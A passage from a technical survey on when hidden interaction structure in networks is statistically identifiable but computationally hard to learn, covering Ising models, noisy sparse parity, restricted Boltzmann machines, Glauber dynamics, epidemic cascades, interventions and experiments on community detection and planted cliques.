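Pairwise systems can have a computational-statistical gap if the observer receives summaries instead of snapshots. For example, a platform might publish how often each account was active and how often each pair was active together, but not the full record. These figures completely determine an Ising model. However, computing the couplings from them is intractable in general, according to *Computationally sufficient statistics for Ising models* (Jayakumar, Shukla and colleagues, 2026).

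They asked how much more detail would make the problem tractable. Their algorithm approximates interaction screening with a polynomial, so it needs only averages of products of a limited number of states. For a fixed accuracy, the number of states per product grows in proportion to the width. This number grows only logarithmically as the weakest coupling shrinks.

In the example with three neighbours and couplings of 0.5, the theorem requires products of up to 12 states. A table of all such averages for 1,000 units would have about 2 × 10²⁷ entries. Jayakumar and colleagues report that, in their experiments, products of several times fewer states were enough. Nobody has shown how far the number of states per product can fall before the problem becomes hard. A full record of snapshots avoids this difficulty because a program can compute any average it needs from the record.

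### Joint effects that no pair reveals

The efficient methods above assume that units interact in pairs. Suppose instead that units A and B are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and that C is +1 if they match and −1 if they don't. Four snapshots are then equally likely: (+, +, +), (+, −, −), (−, +, −) and (−, −, +). Any two units show all four combinations equally often, so every pair is independent, even though any two units determine the third. Given enough data, fitting an Ising model with only pairwise interactions would therefore show no interactions among the three.

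The same construction works with more units. Let y be the product of k out of n independent, unbiased states, with its sign flipped with some probability below one half. This is sparse parity with noise, written with +1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1. Every group of units, including every pair, looks independent unless it contains y and all k units in the product.

The whole system is a Markov random field whose polynomial has a single term, c × y × (the product of the k states). With an error rate of 10%, c is about 1.1. The neighbours of y are exactly the k hidden units. Sparse parity with noise therefore reduces to structure learning, because a program that finds the neighbours in every Markov random field of order k + 1 would solve the parity problem when run on its data.

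Klivans and Meka extended their voting method to joint effects by adding a candidate for every product of states that might matter. The number of snapshots still grows only with log n, but the running time for a field of order t grows like n^t. The reduction suggests that an exponent proportional to t is unavoidable. In their paper on repelling units, Bresler and colleagues also proved that statistical-query algorithms need at least about n^(d/2) steps to learn general networks with up to d neighbours per unit. This proof does not rely on any hardness assumption.

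If the number of units in a joint effect is fixed, n^t is still polynomial time, so by the strict definition there is no gap. A gap appears only if that number grows with n, however slowly. *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024) describes finding a polynomial-time algorithm for any such growing number as a major open problem. It also shows that approximating how many units a parity involves is as hard as learning the parity itself. For a real network of fixed size, the size of the exponent matters more than whether the running time is formally polynomial.

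### Six units among a thousand

Suppose the observer watches 1,000 unbiased units and another unit, y, which is the product of six of them. There are about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ sets of six. Without errors, the right set fits every snapshot, and a wrong one fits each snapshot with probability 1/2. The expected number of wrong sets that fit every snapshot is about one after 50 snapshots and about 0.001 after 60.

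The table shows how the problem changes with the size of the joint effect. The third column gives the number of error-free snapshots after which fewer than one wrong set should remain. The last column assumes a program that checks a billion sets per second.

| Units in the joint effect | Possible sets | Snapshots | Time to try every set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 | 19 | under a millisecond |
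| 4 | 4.1 × 10¹⁰ | 36 | 41 seconds |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 51 | 16 days |
| 8 | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 65 | 760 years |
| 10 | 2.6 × 10²³ | 78 | 8 million years |

Without errors, there are much faster methods than trying every set. With somewhat more than 1,000 snapshots, Gaussian elimination finds the six units almost at once. Sixty snapshots are enough for a program that splits the six into two groups of three. There are only 166 million groups of three, so the program can store the sequence of 60 products for each one and then look for two groups whose sequences multiply to give y.

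Errors spoil both shortcuts. Elimination adds equations together (or multiplies them, in this notation), and their errors accumulate. If each equation is wrong with probability η, the combination of s equations is right with probability

1/2 + (1 − 2η)^s / 2,

as *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* shows. With 10% errors, a combination of ten equations is right 55% of the time, and a combination of fifty is right 50.0007% of the time.

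The amount of information needed hardly changes. About 150 snapshots with 10% errors would almost certainly be enough to identify the right six units, because their product would agree with y more often than that of any other six. But the two groups of three now combine to match y in only about 90% of the snapshots, so the program can't look up the second group directly. It has to find one unusually similar pair among 166 million sequences.

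The light bulb problem is to find a single correlated pair among many random sequences. Comparing every pair takes quadratic time, but methods based on fast matrix multiplication take less. *An Illuminating Algorithm for the Light Bulb Problem* (2018) explains that the fastest known algorithms for sparse parity with noise reduce it to this problem. The algorithm in *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise* (2024) matches the best known running time, about (n/k)^(ωk/3), where ω is the matrix multiplication exponent.

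With ω = 9/4, as in the OpenAI proof that Maier described, the exponent in this running time becomes 0.75k. For six units among 1,000, the formula gives about 10¹⁰ steps. This estimate ignores constants and relies on matrix multiplication methods that are impractical at this size. The exponent still grows in proportion to k, and no known algorithm avoids this when a constant fraction of the data is wrong.

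### How special parity is

Parity is an extreme kind of joint effect. If y instead switches on when at least four of the six units are on, each unit being on raises the probability that y is on from 19% to 50%, so an observer would find all six by checking one unit at a time. A joint effect is invisible in smaller groups of units only if its contributions cancel exactly.

The cancellation also depends on the units being unbiased. If each of the 1,000 units is on 75% of the time, the parity of six of them, with 10% errors, has a correlation of about 0.02 with each of the six and none with the others. About 60,000 snapshots would then be enough to identify the six by testing units one at a time. An observer could therefore avoid searching through 10¹⁵ sets by collecting about 400 times as much data as the search requires. As the biases approach zero, the correlations shrink quickly and this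 method needs much more data.

In *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields*, Chandrasekaran and Klivans (2025) turned this idea into a general theorem. They consider an outcome that depends on at most order log n of n units that form a Markov random field. If the units' biases are shifted slightly at random, an algorithm can learn how the outcome depends on the units in polynomial time. It first learns the units' interaction graph, then uses the graph to search for the units that affect the outcome. The hard cases are therefore rare in the sense that a slight random shift in the biases usually removes them. The theorem doesn't cover a system that somebody has designed to keep its units balanced.

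Time-stamped data can also help. *Bypassing the Noisy Parity Barrier* (2024) uses them to learn joint effects that are hard to find in independent snapshots.

### Units the observer can't see

Hidden units can produce joint effects even when all links are pairwise. The standard model is the restricted Boltzmann machine, an Ising model in which every edge joins a visible unit to a hidden one. The observer gets snapshots of only the visible units.

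Suppose one hidden unit has a bias of 1 and a coupling of 1 to each of three visible units. Averaging over the hidden unit's two states leaves a Markov random field on the visible units, with a coupling of about 0.41 between each pair and a three-way term with coefficient −0.25, even though the full system has no three-way interactions.

Bresler, Koehler and Moitra (2018), in *Learning Restricted Boltzmann Machines via Influence Maximization*, proved that every Markov random field of order r is the distribution of the visible units in some restricted Boltzmann machine whose hidden units each have at most r neighbours. The construction uses several hidden units to create the terms that multiply r states, and others to correct unwanted lower-order terms. These machines can therefore reproduce sparse parity with noise. If that problem needs time n^Ω(k), so does learning which visible units interact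 through hidden units with up to k + 1 neighbours each. The same barrier applies to finding a formula that approximates the probabilities of the visible snapshots, even without identifying the links.

Earlier hardness proofs used more hidden units than visible ones, arranged to imitate a computer circuit. In the new construction, the number of hidden units doesn't grow with n. But *Learning Restricted Boltzmann Machines with Sparse Latent Variables* (2020) points out that this number is exponential in r, so systems with very few hidden units may be easier to learn.

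Some hidden structure is impossible to recover with any amount of data or computation. Bresler and colleagues give an example with two visible units and two hidden ones. One hidden unit makes the visible units tend to agree, and the other makes them tend to disagree by the same amount, so the visible units look like two independent coin flips. One hidden unit linked to three visible units can also produce the same data as three hidden units linked to two each. An observer can at most learn which visible units depend on each other once the states of all the other visible units are known.

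The problem becomes easy again if influences can't cancel. In a ferromagnetic system, all couplings are positive or zero, so units only pull each other towards the same state. Bresler and colleagues give an algorithm for such systems when the biases are also non-negative, each unit has a bounded number of links, and coupling strengths lie within fixed limits. It needs a number of snapshots logarithmic in n and about n² steps.

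To study a visible unit i, the algorithm looks for a set S of other visible units that makes i most likely to be +1 when all of S are +1. Each unit added to S helps less than it would have helped a smaller set, so adding the most helpful unit at each step gives a set nearly as good as the best one. Any set close enough to the best must include all the units that share a hidden neighbour with i, and the algorithm then removes the rest.

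*Learning Restricted Boltzmann Machines with Arbitrary External Fields* (2019) explains why the hardness result doesn't apply to ferromagnetic systems, even when biases can have either sign. Any two visible units with a common hidden neighbour have a positive pairwise term, and nothing else in the system can cancel it. A noisy parity has no pairwise terms, so a ferromagnetic system can't represent one.

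This covers a simple form of hidden coordination, in which many accounts copy one unseen leader. It also covers the case where some accounts copy the leader and others oppose it, because swapping the labels of the opponents' two states makes all the couplings positive. The visible graph can still mislead, since 20 followers of one hidden leader look like a group in which all 190 pairs influence each other directly.

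## What observation over time and intervention add

Two snapshots of a large system usually differ in hundreds of units, so isolating the effect of one unit on another requires averaging over the states of the others. When the interaction is a parity, that average is zero. A record of changes over time is closer to an experiment. If unit i updates, unit j then changes, and i updates again a moment later, nearly all the other units are still in the same state, so any consistent difference between the two updates of i must come from j.

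### One unit at a time

The standard model for such records is Glauber dynamics. Each unit updates at random times, on average once per unit of time. When a unit updates, it draws a new state from the probabilities that the model gives it for its neighbours' current states, and every other unit keeps its state. The new state is often the same as the old one. Economists use this process to model people who keep reconsidering a choice between two technologies and usually pick the one their contacts favour.

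Suppose i has two neighbours, j and k, with couplings of 0.5 and no bias. While k is +1, i updates to +1 with probability 0.88 if j is +1 and 0.50 if j is −1. While k is −1, these probabilities are 0.50 and 0.12. In both cases, changing j from −1 to +1 raises the probability by 0.38. An observer can therefore add up comparisons from many moments without knowing k's state, or even that k exists.

Bresler, Gamarnik and Shah (2014) turned this idea into an algorithm in *Learning graphical models from the Glauber dynamics*. The algorithm divides the record into short windows and, for each pair (i, j), selects the windows in which i updates, j changes, and i updates again. It counts how often i moves in the same direction as j, subtracts how often it moves in the opposite direction, and draws an edge if the result is far enough from zero.

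Only the neighbours of i can disturb the comparison, so there is no need to wait for windows in which no other unit updates, which would take time of order n². If i has at most d neighbours, a window much shorter than 1/d is usually free of disturbance. With couplings within fixed limits, about log n updates per unit are then enough, and the algorithm takes about n² log n steps. As with snapshots, the amount of data must grow exponentially with the total coupling strength at a unit.

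This result helps when independent snapshots are unavailable, but it doesn't close a gap, because Bresler's snapshot method for pairwise systems is about equally fast. With strong couplings, a population can stay mostly at +1 for a time exponential in n, and an observer during that time sees only one part of the distribution. The algorithm of Bresler and colleagues works from any starting state.

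### Joint effects become learnable

The same comparison fails for a parity. Let y be the product of six units among 1,000, with 10% errors, as in the snapshot example. Under Glauber dynamics, y updates to +1 with probability 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the product of the six, and changing any one of them switches between these probabilities. The change raises the probability by 0.8 half the time and lowers it by 0.8 the other half, so the average difference is zero.

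In *Bypassing the Noisy Parity Barrier*, Gaitonde, Moitra and Mossel solved this problem by using two updates of i on each side of the change in j. An example with coins shows why two updates are better than one. Suppose a bag contains either only fair coins, or equal numbers of coins that always land heads and coins that always land tails. Tossing each coin once gives about half heads in both cases. Tossing each coin twice distinguishes the cases, because the two tosses always agree for the trick coins but agree only about half the time for the fair ones.

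Their algorithm looks for short windows with the update pattern i, i, j, i, i. Let Y₁ to Y₄ be 1 if the corresponding update of i gives +1, and 0 otherwise. The algorithm averages

Z = Y₁Y₂ − 2Y₁Y₃ + Y₃Y₄.

If i updates to +1 with probability p before j changes and p′ afterwards, the expected value of Z is p² − 2pp′ + p′² = (p − p′)². Because a square is never negative, these values can't cancel. For the parity, the expected value is 0.64 whenever j changes, regardless of the other units' states. If i doesn't depend on j, it is zero, apart from a small error from windows in which another neighbour updates.

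The middle term uses Y₁ rather than Y₂ because the state of i just before j updates can influence how j updates, which would bias the comparison. By then, Y₂ has replaced Y₁, so Y₁ can no longer affect j. Gaitonde, Moitra and Mossel say that the earlier analysis by Bresler and colleagues overlooked this kind of bias, but that a modified version of the algorithm avoids it. They also proved that no local test of this kind works for every system with three-way effects if it uses only one update of i for each state of j.

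For interactions among any fixed number of units, the algorithm needs about n log n updates in total and n² log n steps. With snapshots, the exponent of n in the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of units that interact. The algorithm does not contradict the hardness of sparse parity with noise, because nobody can turn independent snapshots into a record of consecutive updates.

The method finds links that snapshots can't reveal even with unlimited data. If a system's only interaction is a product of all its units and the observer can't see one of them, snapshots of the others look exactly like independent coin flips. But a hidden unit rarely changes within a short window, so the comparison still detects links between the visible units. This requires the hidden units to follow the same model, including the limit on neighbours.

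The size of the joint effect still affects the method's requirements through the constants. For the parity of six units among 1,000, the explicit constants in the theorem give a requirement of more than 10¹⁰⁰ updates of each unit. In practice the method does far better. In tests with 40 units, seven of them in a joint effect, a version with shorter records and a ranking instead of a fixed threshold found most of the seven within 25 minutes in 90% of trials. Klivans and Meka's snapshot method never found most of them in that time.

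### When failed updates leave no trace

These algorithms require a record of every update, including those that leave the state unchanged. An online shop might record that somebody looked at a product again and didn't buy it, but most records contain only the changes. If a unit's state stays the same, the unit may not have updated, its neighbours may have made its current state more likely, or it may have kept that state by chance. The observer also can't analyse the recorded updates in the usual way, because they include only the updates that changed the state.

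*Better Models and Algorithms for Learning Ising Models from Dynamics* (Gaitonde, Moitra and Mossel, 2025) solves this problem for pairwise systems. It compares two sequences within a short window, i-i-j-j and j-i-i-j, in which each unit changes and then changes back. If i and j don't interact, the sequences are equally likely. If they do, j's state can affect the chance that i switches away and back, and j is in its original state during i's changes in the first sequence but in the opposite state in the second. That chance is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is i's probability of updating to +1. In the example with two neighbours, starting with j and k both at +1, p(1 − p) is 0.105 for i-i-j-j and 0.25 for j-i-i-j, so the second sequence is 2.4 times as likely.

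When j starts at −1, the ratio is reversed, so averages can cancel again. The algorithm again avoids this by using a square, which here requires sequences of eight changes. The test misses a link between i and j if they have no other neighbours and no bias, because changing j then turns p into 1 − p and leaves p(1 − p) the same. After the algorithm has found all other links, only such isolated pairs can remain, and ordinary correlations over time reveal them.

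The running time is again about n² log n, with a factor that is polynomial in d. But eight changes of the same two units in quick succession are very rare. If the window allows 0.01 units of time per change, which is reasonable for ten neighbours, fewer than one window in 10¹⁶ contains a given sequence. An observer of a real system would need a statistic that discards less of the data.

Other work extends the approach from two states to continuous values. *Learning Gaussian Graphical Models from a Glauber Trajectory Without Mixing* (2026) infers the links from a single record, without waiting for the system to settle. In *Mixing-Free and Signal-Optimal Learning of Gaussian Graphical Models from Glauber Dynamics* (2026), each updating unit's new value is a weighted sum of its neighbours' values plus noise, a rule also used in models of opinion formation.

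### Tracing links from cascades

Rumours, purchases and computer worms spread in cascades, in which each unit changes at most once. The observer knows when each unit changed, but not which unit it caught the change from. Netrapalli and Sanghavi (2012) studied a simple version in *Finding the Graph of Epidemic Cascades*. In their model, a few random units start active. Each active unit has one chance to infect each of its contacts in the next time step, and then becomes permanently inactive.

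The table shows three cascades among four units, with the step at which each unit became active.

| Cascade | A | B | C | D | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | A infected B and D; B or D (or both) infected C |
| 2 | never | 0 | 1 | never | B infected C |
| 3 | never | never | never | 0 | D infected nobody |

Infections prove that links exist, while failures to infect only make links less likely. Suppose D is active in ten cascades and C never follows. If real links transmit half the time, a link from D to C would have about a 0.1% chance of failing all ten times.

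To combine such evidence, let p(j) be the probability that an active unit j infects C, and write θ(j) = −ln(1 − p(j)). The logarithm of the probability of C's behaviour in the three cascades is then

−θ(A) + ln(1 − exp(−θ(B) − θ(D))) + ln(1 − exp(−θ(B))) − θ(D).

The terms −θ(A) and −θ(D) come from failures to infect C, and the logarithms come from steps in which at least one active unit must have succeeded. The expression is largest when θ(A) and θ(D) are zero and p(B) is 1, which points to B as the only source for C. Each unit has one such expression with a single peak, so a program can find the peaks quickly by moving uphill.

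Netrapalli and Sanghavi proved that this method finds the d units that can infect a given unit once that unit has been infected about d² log n times. On trees, about d log n infections are enough for a greedy method, which repeatedly picks the unit that could explain the most remaining infections. No method can succeed with fewer than order d log n infections. These results assume that outbreaks die out fairly quickly. Observing enough infections of a unit can take many more cascades than infections. If the unit starts out active in 1% of cascades, for example, observing 100 infections can take up to 10,000 cascades.

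Abrahao, Chierichetti and colleagues (2013), in *Trace Complexity of Network Inference*, considered cascades that start at a single random unit and cross each link after a random delay. Only the link between the first two units is certain, because either of them could have infected the third, and later units have even more possible sources. Their simplest algorithm therefore records only the first link of each cascade. If every unit has at most Δ links and no link ever fails to transmit, the algorithm finds all the links among n units from about nΔ log n cascades, or about 140,000 for 1,000 units with up to ten links each.

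Even with unlimited computing time, no method can do much better in general, because at least on the order of nΔ/(log Δ)² cascades are necessary. In a group where everyone is linked to everyone else, for instance, removing one link hardly changes the order in which the infection spreads. The later part of a cascade is more useful in simpler networks. Trees need only about log n cascades, and so do networks with a bounded number of links per unit if every cascade reaches everyone. Learning only how many links units typically have takes about n cascades.

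The two sets of results are closer than they look. Netrapalli and Sanghavi's cascades start at many places at once, so each contains many small outbreaks. If only one unit in n starts out active, their bound becomes about n × d² log n cascades, which is close to the other bound.

Where cascades start also matters. Abrahao and colleagues give the example of a chain in which each link works half the time. If every cascade starts at the same end of a chain of 20 units, only about one in 520,000 reaches the other end. An observer who could start cascades anywhere would avoid this problem.

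### Setting a unit's state

Starting a cascade at a chosen unit is an intervention, because the observer changes something and watches what responds. When y depends on the parity of six units among 1,000, the observer can find those six by flipping one unit at a time, holding the rest fixed, and noting which flips change the usual value of y.

Each reading is wrong 10% of the time, so the observer takes the majority of 19 readings, which is wrong about 4 times in a million. Testing all 1,000 units takes about 19,000 readings and gives a better than 99% chance of classifying every unit correctly. The number of readings grows slightly faster than the number of units, and it hardly depends on how many units the parity involves. An exhaustive search through snapshots needs far less data but far more computation.

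The barrier disappears because the observer can read y repeatedly with the same inputs. In snapshots, every reading comes with a new random combination of the 1,000 units, so the observer can't average out the errors without already knowing which units matter.

Flipping several units at once is faster still, because y changes sign exactly when the flipped group contains an odd number of the six. The BCH code, a standard error-correcting code, provides 60 groups for which no two sets of six units give the same pattern of responses. Its decoder quickly finds the six from the pattern. With 13 readings per group, about 800 readings are enough.

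Interventions can also show the direction of influence, which the coupling in an Ising model doesn't. If setting A changes B but setting B doesn't change A, the influence runs from A to B. Separating direct from indirect effects is harder. In the chain A–B–C, setting A also tends to change C unless the observer holds B fixed. An observer who can set only one unit at a time learns which units each intervention eventually affects, but has to guess the direct links from the order of the responses.

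Changes that occur on their own can sometimes serve as interventions for an observer who can only watch. When units change one at a time and there are no errors, a parity changes exactly when one of its relevant units does, so those units are trivial to find. *Bypassing the Noisy Parity Barrier* addresses the harder case of real responses, which are noisy and may come only after other units have changed.

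### Sampling too slowly, and other limits

The advantage of a record over snapshots depends on seeing the system often enough. Bresler and colleagues left intermittent observation as an open question in 2014, but a simple calculation shows how quickly the advantage can vanish. Suppose each of the 1,000 units redraws its state at random about once a minute, and the observer records all of them and y at fixed intervals. For each unit, the observer checks whether y tends to change between consecutive records when that unit does. If s is the interval in minutes, the correlation between the two kinds of change for one of the six relevant units is close to

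0.64 × e^(−5s) × √(1 − e^(−2s)),

where the factor e^(−5s) comes from the other five units, which may change in the meantime. The table gives the approximate number of records this test needs to pick out the six.

| Interval | Correlation | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 0.18 | 900 |
| 1 minute | 0.004 | 1.7 million |
| 2 minutes | 0.00003 | 34 billion |
| 3 minutes | 0.0000002 | 7 × 10¹⁴ |

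If the observer samples every three minutes, collecting the data would take about four billion years. The records are then practically independent snapshots, so the observer has to search through sets of six again. Slow sampling would hinder the detection of a pairwise influence much less, because such an influence also shows up in snapshots.

Even a perfect record may not help if all units update together. Suppose every unit redraws its state in each round, and y takes the product of six states from the round before, with 10% errors. Each round is then a new, independent example of sparse parity with noise. The observer knows exactly what happened and when, but never sees one unit change while the others stay the same. Separate updates, rather than the time stamps themselves, make the parity learnable.

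Hidden common causes can produce false links. If a hidden source regularly reaches A first and B one step later, the cascades look as though A infects B. Intervening on A would expose the mistake, because B wouldn't respond. The guarantee for hidden units in Glauber dynamics doesn't cover a hidden unit that changes often enough to affect both i and j within the same short window.

Recorded times can also be wrong, which can make effects appear to come before their causes. *Learning Graphs from Noisy Epidemic Cascades* (Hoffmann and Caramanis, 2019) presents a method for this case. For networks with a bounded number of links, the method can still recover the structure from very weak observations, using nearly as few cascades as possible.

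All these methods also pool evidence from many moments and assume that the links stay the same. If a comparison needs 900 records and the influence lasts for only 100, the observer will probably miss it. *Learning Mixtures of Graphs from Epidemic Cascades* (2019) relaxes this assumption by allowing different cascades to spread over different graphs, when the observer doesn't know which graph each one used. Under certain conditions, about n log n cascades are enough to estimate all the links to a fixed accuracy. But the graphs must stay fixed, so the result doesn't cover a network whose members keep changing whom they listen to.

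## Experiments on simulated and real networks

An experiment can show whether a given program finds a hidden structure in networks of a given size, but not that every fast program would fail. When a program fails, the data may contain too little information, the program may assume the wrong model, or unobserved units may distort the pattern. The failure comes from a lack of computing time only when none of these is the cause. Simulations are best for separating the causes because the researcher planted the structure and knows the right answer.

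### Accuracy around the community detection threshold

Decelle and colleagues measured accuracy by the overlap, which is 1 for a perfect labelling and 0 for guessing. With two groups and an average of three links per vertex, the groups should in theory become detectable once a link inside a group is 3.73 times as likely as a link between groups. Belief propagation matched this prediction on large simulated graphs, where the overlap was zero below this threshold and rose steadily above it. A slower method, which samples groupings according to their probability, gave nearly the same results. The number of rounds that belief propagation needed rose steeply near the threshold, so a program with a fixed time limit can fail there even though the method works.

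Older spectral methods start to fail well above the threshold. Krzakala and colleagues introduced the non-backtracking matrix in *Spectral redemption* (2013) and tested it on graphs of 100,000 vertices, with 20 graphs for each setting. It was nearly as accurate as belief propagation down to the threshold, while four standard matrices did no better than guessing over part of the range above the threshold. In an example with three groups and 30,000 vertices, the new matrix gave about 81% correct labels, compared with about 34% for the adjacency matrix and 33% for guessing. Someone who had tried only the standard methods might have concluded that the graph held no usable information.

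The threshold is already visible in networks of moderate size. *Community Detection in the Labelled Stochastic Block Model* (2012) reports simulations of networks with 5,000 vertices and labelled links. The overlap achieved by belief propagation was close to zero below the conjectured threshold and positive above it.

The transition is less sharp in smaller networks, partly because two graphs from the same model can differ in how strongly their groups show. *Finite-size analysis of the detectability limit of the stochastic block model* (2017) therefore distinguishes between groups that are detectable on average and groups that are detectable in one particular network. One reason graphs differ is chance variation in the numbers of links inside and between the groups. For two groups and an average degree of 5, the threshold is a − b ≈ 4.47. By a rough calculation, this variation shifts the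 effective a − b by about 0.63 in a network of 100 vertices, 0.2 in one of 1,000 and 0.006 in one of a million. With 100 vertices, a model somewhat below the threshold will often produce a network that is effectively above it.

Belief propagation works better on small graphs than its derivation suggests. Decelle and colleagues averaged over 400 graphs from the benchmark with 128 vertices in four groups and found that its results were close to the exact ones, although such small graphs contain many short loops.

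### When annealing fails and another method works

Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022), in *Limits and performances of algorithms based on simulated annealing*, studied the five-colour problem, where belief propagation succeeds once the average degree exceeds 16. Simulated annealing starts from random colours and repeatedly tries to recolour a vertex. It accepts every change that reduces the number of links between vertices of the same colour, and some changes that increase it, but fewer as a parameter called the temperature falls.

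On graphs of 100,000 vertices, annealing found the groups when the average degree was above 18 and never when it was below. Earlier work had stated that annealing succeeds everywhere above 16. Between 16 and 18, annealing got stuck in colourings that have few clashes but no relation to the true groups.

Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi largely removed this problem by annealing several copies at once and favouring agreement between them. The good colourings near the true groups form a larger cluster than those around any single false solution, so several copies can settle there more easily. At degree 17, just two copies found the groups in nine of ten graphs, and the threshold for coupled copies again seems to be 16.

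Coupled annealing works quite differently from belief propagation but also fails at about 16, which makes the barrier there more convincing than the failure of belief propagation alone would. The agreement of spectral methods adds less, because the non-backtracking matrix is a simplified form of belief propagation.

The size of the graphs also mattered. At degree 17, ordinary annealing succeeded on every graph of 1,000 or 10,000 vertices and failed on every graph of 100,000. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi trace this to the temperature at which a random colouring becomes unstable and the program starts to drift towards the true groups. This temperature is considerably higher in small graphs, so the program reaches it before getting trapped in false solutions. Simulations that stopped at 10,000 vertices would therefore have been misleading about large networks, though they are the relevant ones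 for a real network of that size.

### Planted cliques among 10,000 vertices

*Hard Optimization Problems have Soft Edges* (Marino and Kirkpatrick, 2022) tested the message-passing algorithm of Deshpande and Montanari on graphs of 10,000 vertices, with 100 graphs for each clique size. The algorithm recovered the cliques in fewer graphs as their size fell towards the theoretical limit of 61 vertices, and it hardly ever succeeded at or below that limit.

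A much simpler greedy search did better. It starts from one vertex and keeps a list of candidates, the vertices linked to every vertex chosen so far. At each step it adds the candidate with the most links to other candidates. The program repeats this from each vertex in turn until it finds a clique about two vertices larger than any that should arise by chance. Such a clique must consist largely of planted vertices, and a short clean-up step finds the remaining planted vertices.

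This search recovered nearly every clique of 61 to 100 vertices, and some as small as 40. A slower version that starts from every linked pair found cliques of 35 vertices in all five graphs tested and cliques of 30 in two out of five, but none of 25. The largest clique expected by chance has 21 vertices.

In practice, the greedy search therefore reaches about the same clique size as the treewidth-2 algorithm of Kunisky and Mao does in theory. Starting from single vertices, it was also faster than message passing at every clique size where either method worked, and several hundred times faster for cliques of 100.

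These results don't weaken the case for a barrier at order √n. If the greedy search could find cliques whose size grows more slowly than √n, its success curves would shift towards smaller multiples of √n in larger graphs. Marino and Kirkpatrick saw no such shift between 2,000 and 40,000 vertices, although that is a narrow range for judging a trend.

In *Parallel Tempering for the planted clique problem*, Angelini (2018) used parallel tempering to run 19 copies of a random search at different temperatures, occasionally swapping neighbouring copies. The hot copies move freely and can help the search escape dead ends. Surprisingly, the program found planted cliques almost as small as the largest cliques that occur by chance, and its running time grew like n^5.8. If that continued for all n, the planted clique conjecture would be false.

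Angelini concedes that the graphs may be too small to show whether the running time is polynomial. Exhaustive search takes n^O(log n) steps, which is hard to distinguish from polynomial growth over a short range of graph sizes. For example, a running time of this type that grows like n⁵ around 1,000 vertices would grow like n^6.7 around 10,000. With 20 graphs per point, such a gradual change in the exponent is hard to detect. Angelini also found power-law growth in a related problem on sparse graphs, where exhaustive search takes exponential time, and takes this as support for polynomial growth here. But the annealing experiments show that a random search can succeed at 10,000 vertices and fail at 100,000. *Mismatching as a tool to enhance algorithmic performances of Monte Carlo methods* (2021) says the polynomial behaviour holds for relatively small graphs and notes that a theoretical analysis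 is missing.

### Starting the search from the true answer

When a program fails on simulated data, a researcher can check whether the data or the search caused the failure by comparing a run from a random start with a run from the true groups. Decelle and colleagues used this test to find the hard region for five colours. If the two runs reach different end points, the researcher also compares the total probability of the groupings around each one, which belief propagation estimates as a free energy.

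If both runs end at the uninformative solution, the graph doesn't keep the algorithm at the right answer even when it starts there, and more computing time won't help. This happened for two and four groups below the threshold. If the second run stays near the truth and the groupings there have the larger total probability, an exhaustive search would find them, so the first run failed for computational reasons. This happens in the hard region for five colours.

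Comparing the probabilities is essential because a run can stay near the truth even when no method could identify it, as Angelini's experiments on planted cliques show. In graphs with 10,000 vertices, belief propagation started near the planted clique stayed there for cliques as small as about 17 vertices. But the planted solution was the more probable one only above about 21 vertices, which is also the size of the largest cliques that occur by chance. From a random start, belief propagation needs a clique of about 61 vertices. Its failures between 21 and 61 are therefore computational, while those between 17 and 21 are statistical.

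Even so, the test explains the failure of only one algorithm. Greedy search is also fast, and it finds many of the cliques of sizes between 30 and 61 that belief propagation misses. To argue that a problem is hard, a researcher also has to show that other kinds of algorithm fail in the same range and keep failing as the networks grow.

The test also requires the right model. Decelle and colleagues simulated a network with two groups in which links between groups were 0.15 times as likely as links within them. When belief propagation had to estimate this ratio as well as the groups, it succeeded if the initial guess for the ratio was low, but settled on the uninformative solution if the guess was above 0.36. Trying several starting values remedies this and takes little computation.

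### Recorded labels are not the true groups

Researchers usually test community detection on real networks by comparing the detected communities with recorded labels, such as people's ethnicity or the function of a gene. The match is often poor. *Community detection in networks* (2014) tested popular algorithms on a collection of such networks and found that none matched the labels well.

Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, argue that a mismatch between a network's node labels and the groups an algorithm detects is weak evidence about the algorithm's quality. A mismatch has four possible explanations: the labels are unrelated to the links, the labels and the detected groups reflect different aspects of the network, the network has no detectable groups, or the algorithm performed badly, which is what most studies assume.

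The main example is a karate club with 34 members that split into two factions after a dispute. Many papers treat the factions as the correct division of the network. However, a division into leaders and followers fits the network better under the standard block model, while the factions fit better under a version that allows for members with unusually many links. If the only recorded labels had been the names of the club's officers, the standard model might have looked like the better one, even though the network was the same. One member supported the president but joined the instructor's faction because he was two weeks from his black belt exam and would otherwise have had to start again as a novice, a reason no algorithm could learn from the friendships.

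Peel and colleagues also proved two theorems. The first is that any network could have arisen from several processes with different true groups, so the links alone never determine the true groups. The second is that every method has the same accuracy when averaged over all possible community detection problems. The second theorem is less discouraging than it sounds, because the average gives equal weight to problems that nobody will ever meet. Peel and colleagues point out that one method can still be the best for a particular kind of network.

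In *Evaluating Overfit and Underfit in Models of Network Community Structure*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and Clauset (2018) tested 16 algorithms on 572 real networks without using labels. About a third of the networks were biological, and the rest were mostly social, economic, technological or transport networks. They hid some of the links, ran each algorithm on what remained to find communities, and checked how well those communities predicted the hidden links. Ding and colleagues used the same technique in their proof about the block model.

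No algorithm was best on every network, and some found ten times as many communities as others. Many overfitted, describing the visible links well but predicting the hidden ones badly. The best general method was a block model that chooses the number of groups by minimum description length. This principle justifies an extra group only if the group shortens the description of the links by more than the length of its own description.

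Much of this disagreement arises because the algorithms search for different things, not because computing time is limited. Modularity, for example, is a popular score that compares the number of links inside groups with the number expected by chance. In a network with M links, the division with the highest modularity merges communities smaller than order √M, so even a perfect search for that division would miss them.

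Large differences between methods in simulations can also disappear on real benchmarks. In the 2013 experiments by Krzakala and colleagues, the non-backtracking matrix found the communities in several well-known real networks about as accurately as other spectral methods did. Two of the most popular test cases, the karate club and a network of political books, are small and have easily identifiable groups, according to Decelle and colleagues, so they reveal little about behaviour near a threshold. *Bayesian stochastic blockmodeling* (2017) criticises many simulated comparisons for ignoring the limits on detection, so some failures attributed to the algorithms may have been unavoidable.

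### Inferring interactions from real measurements

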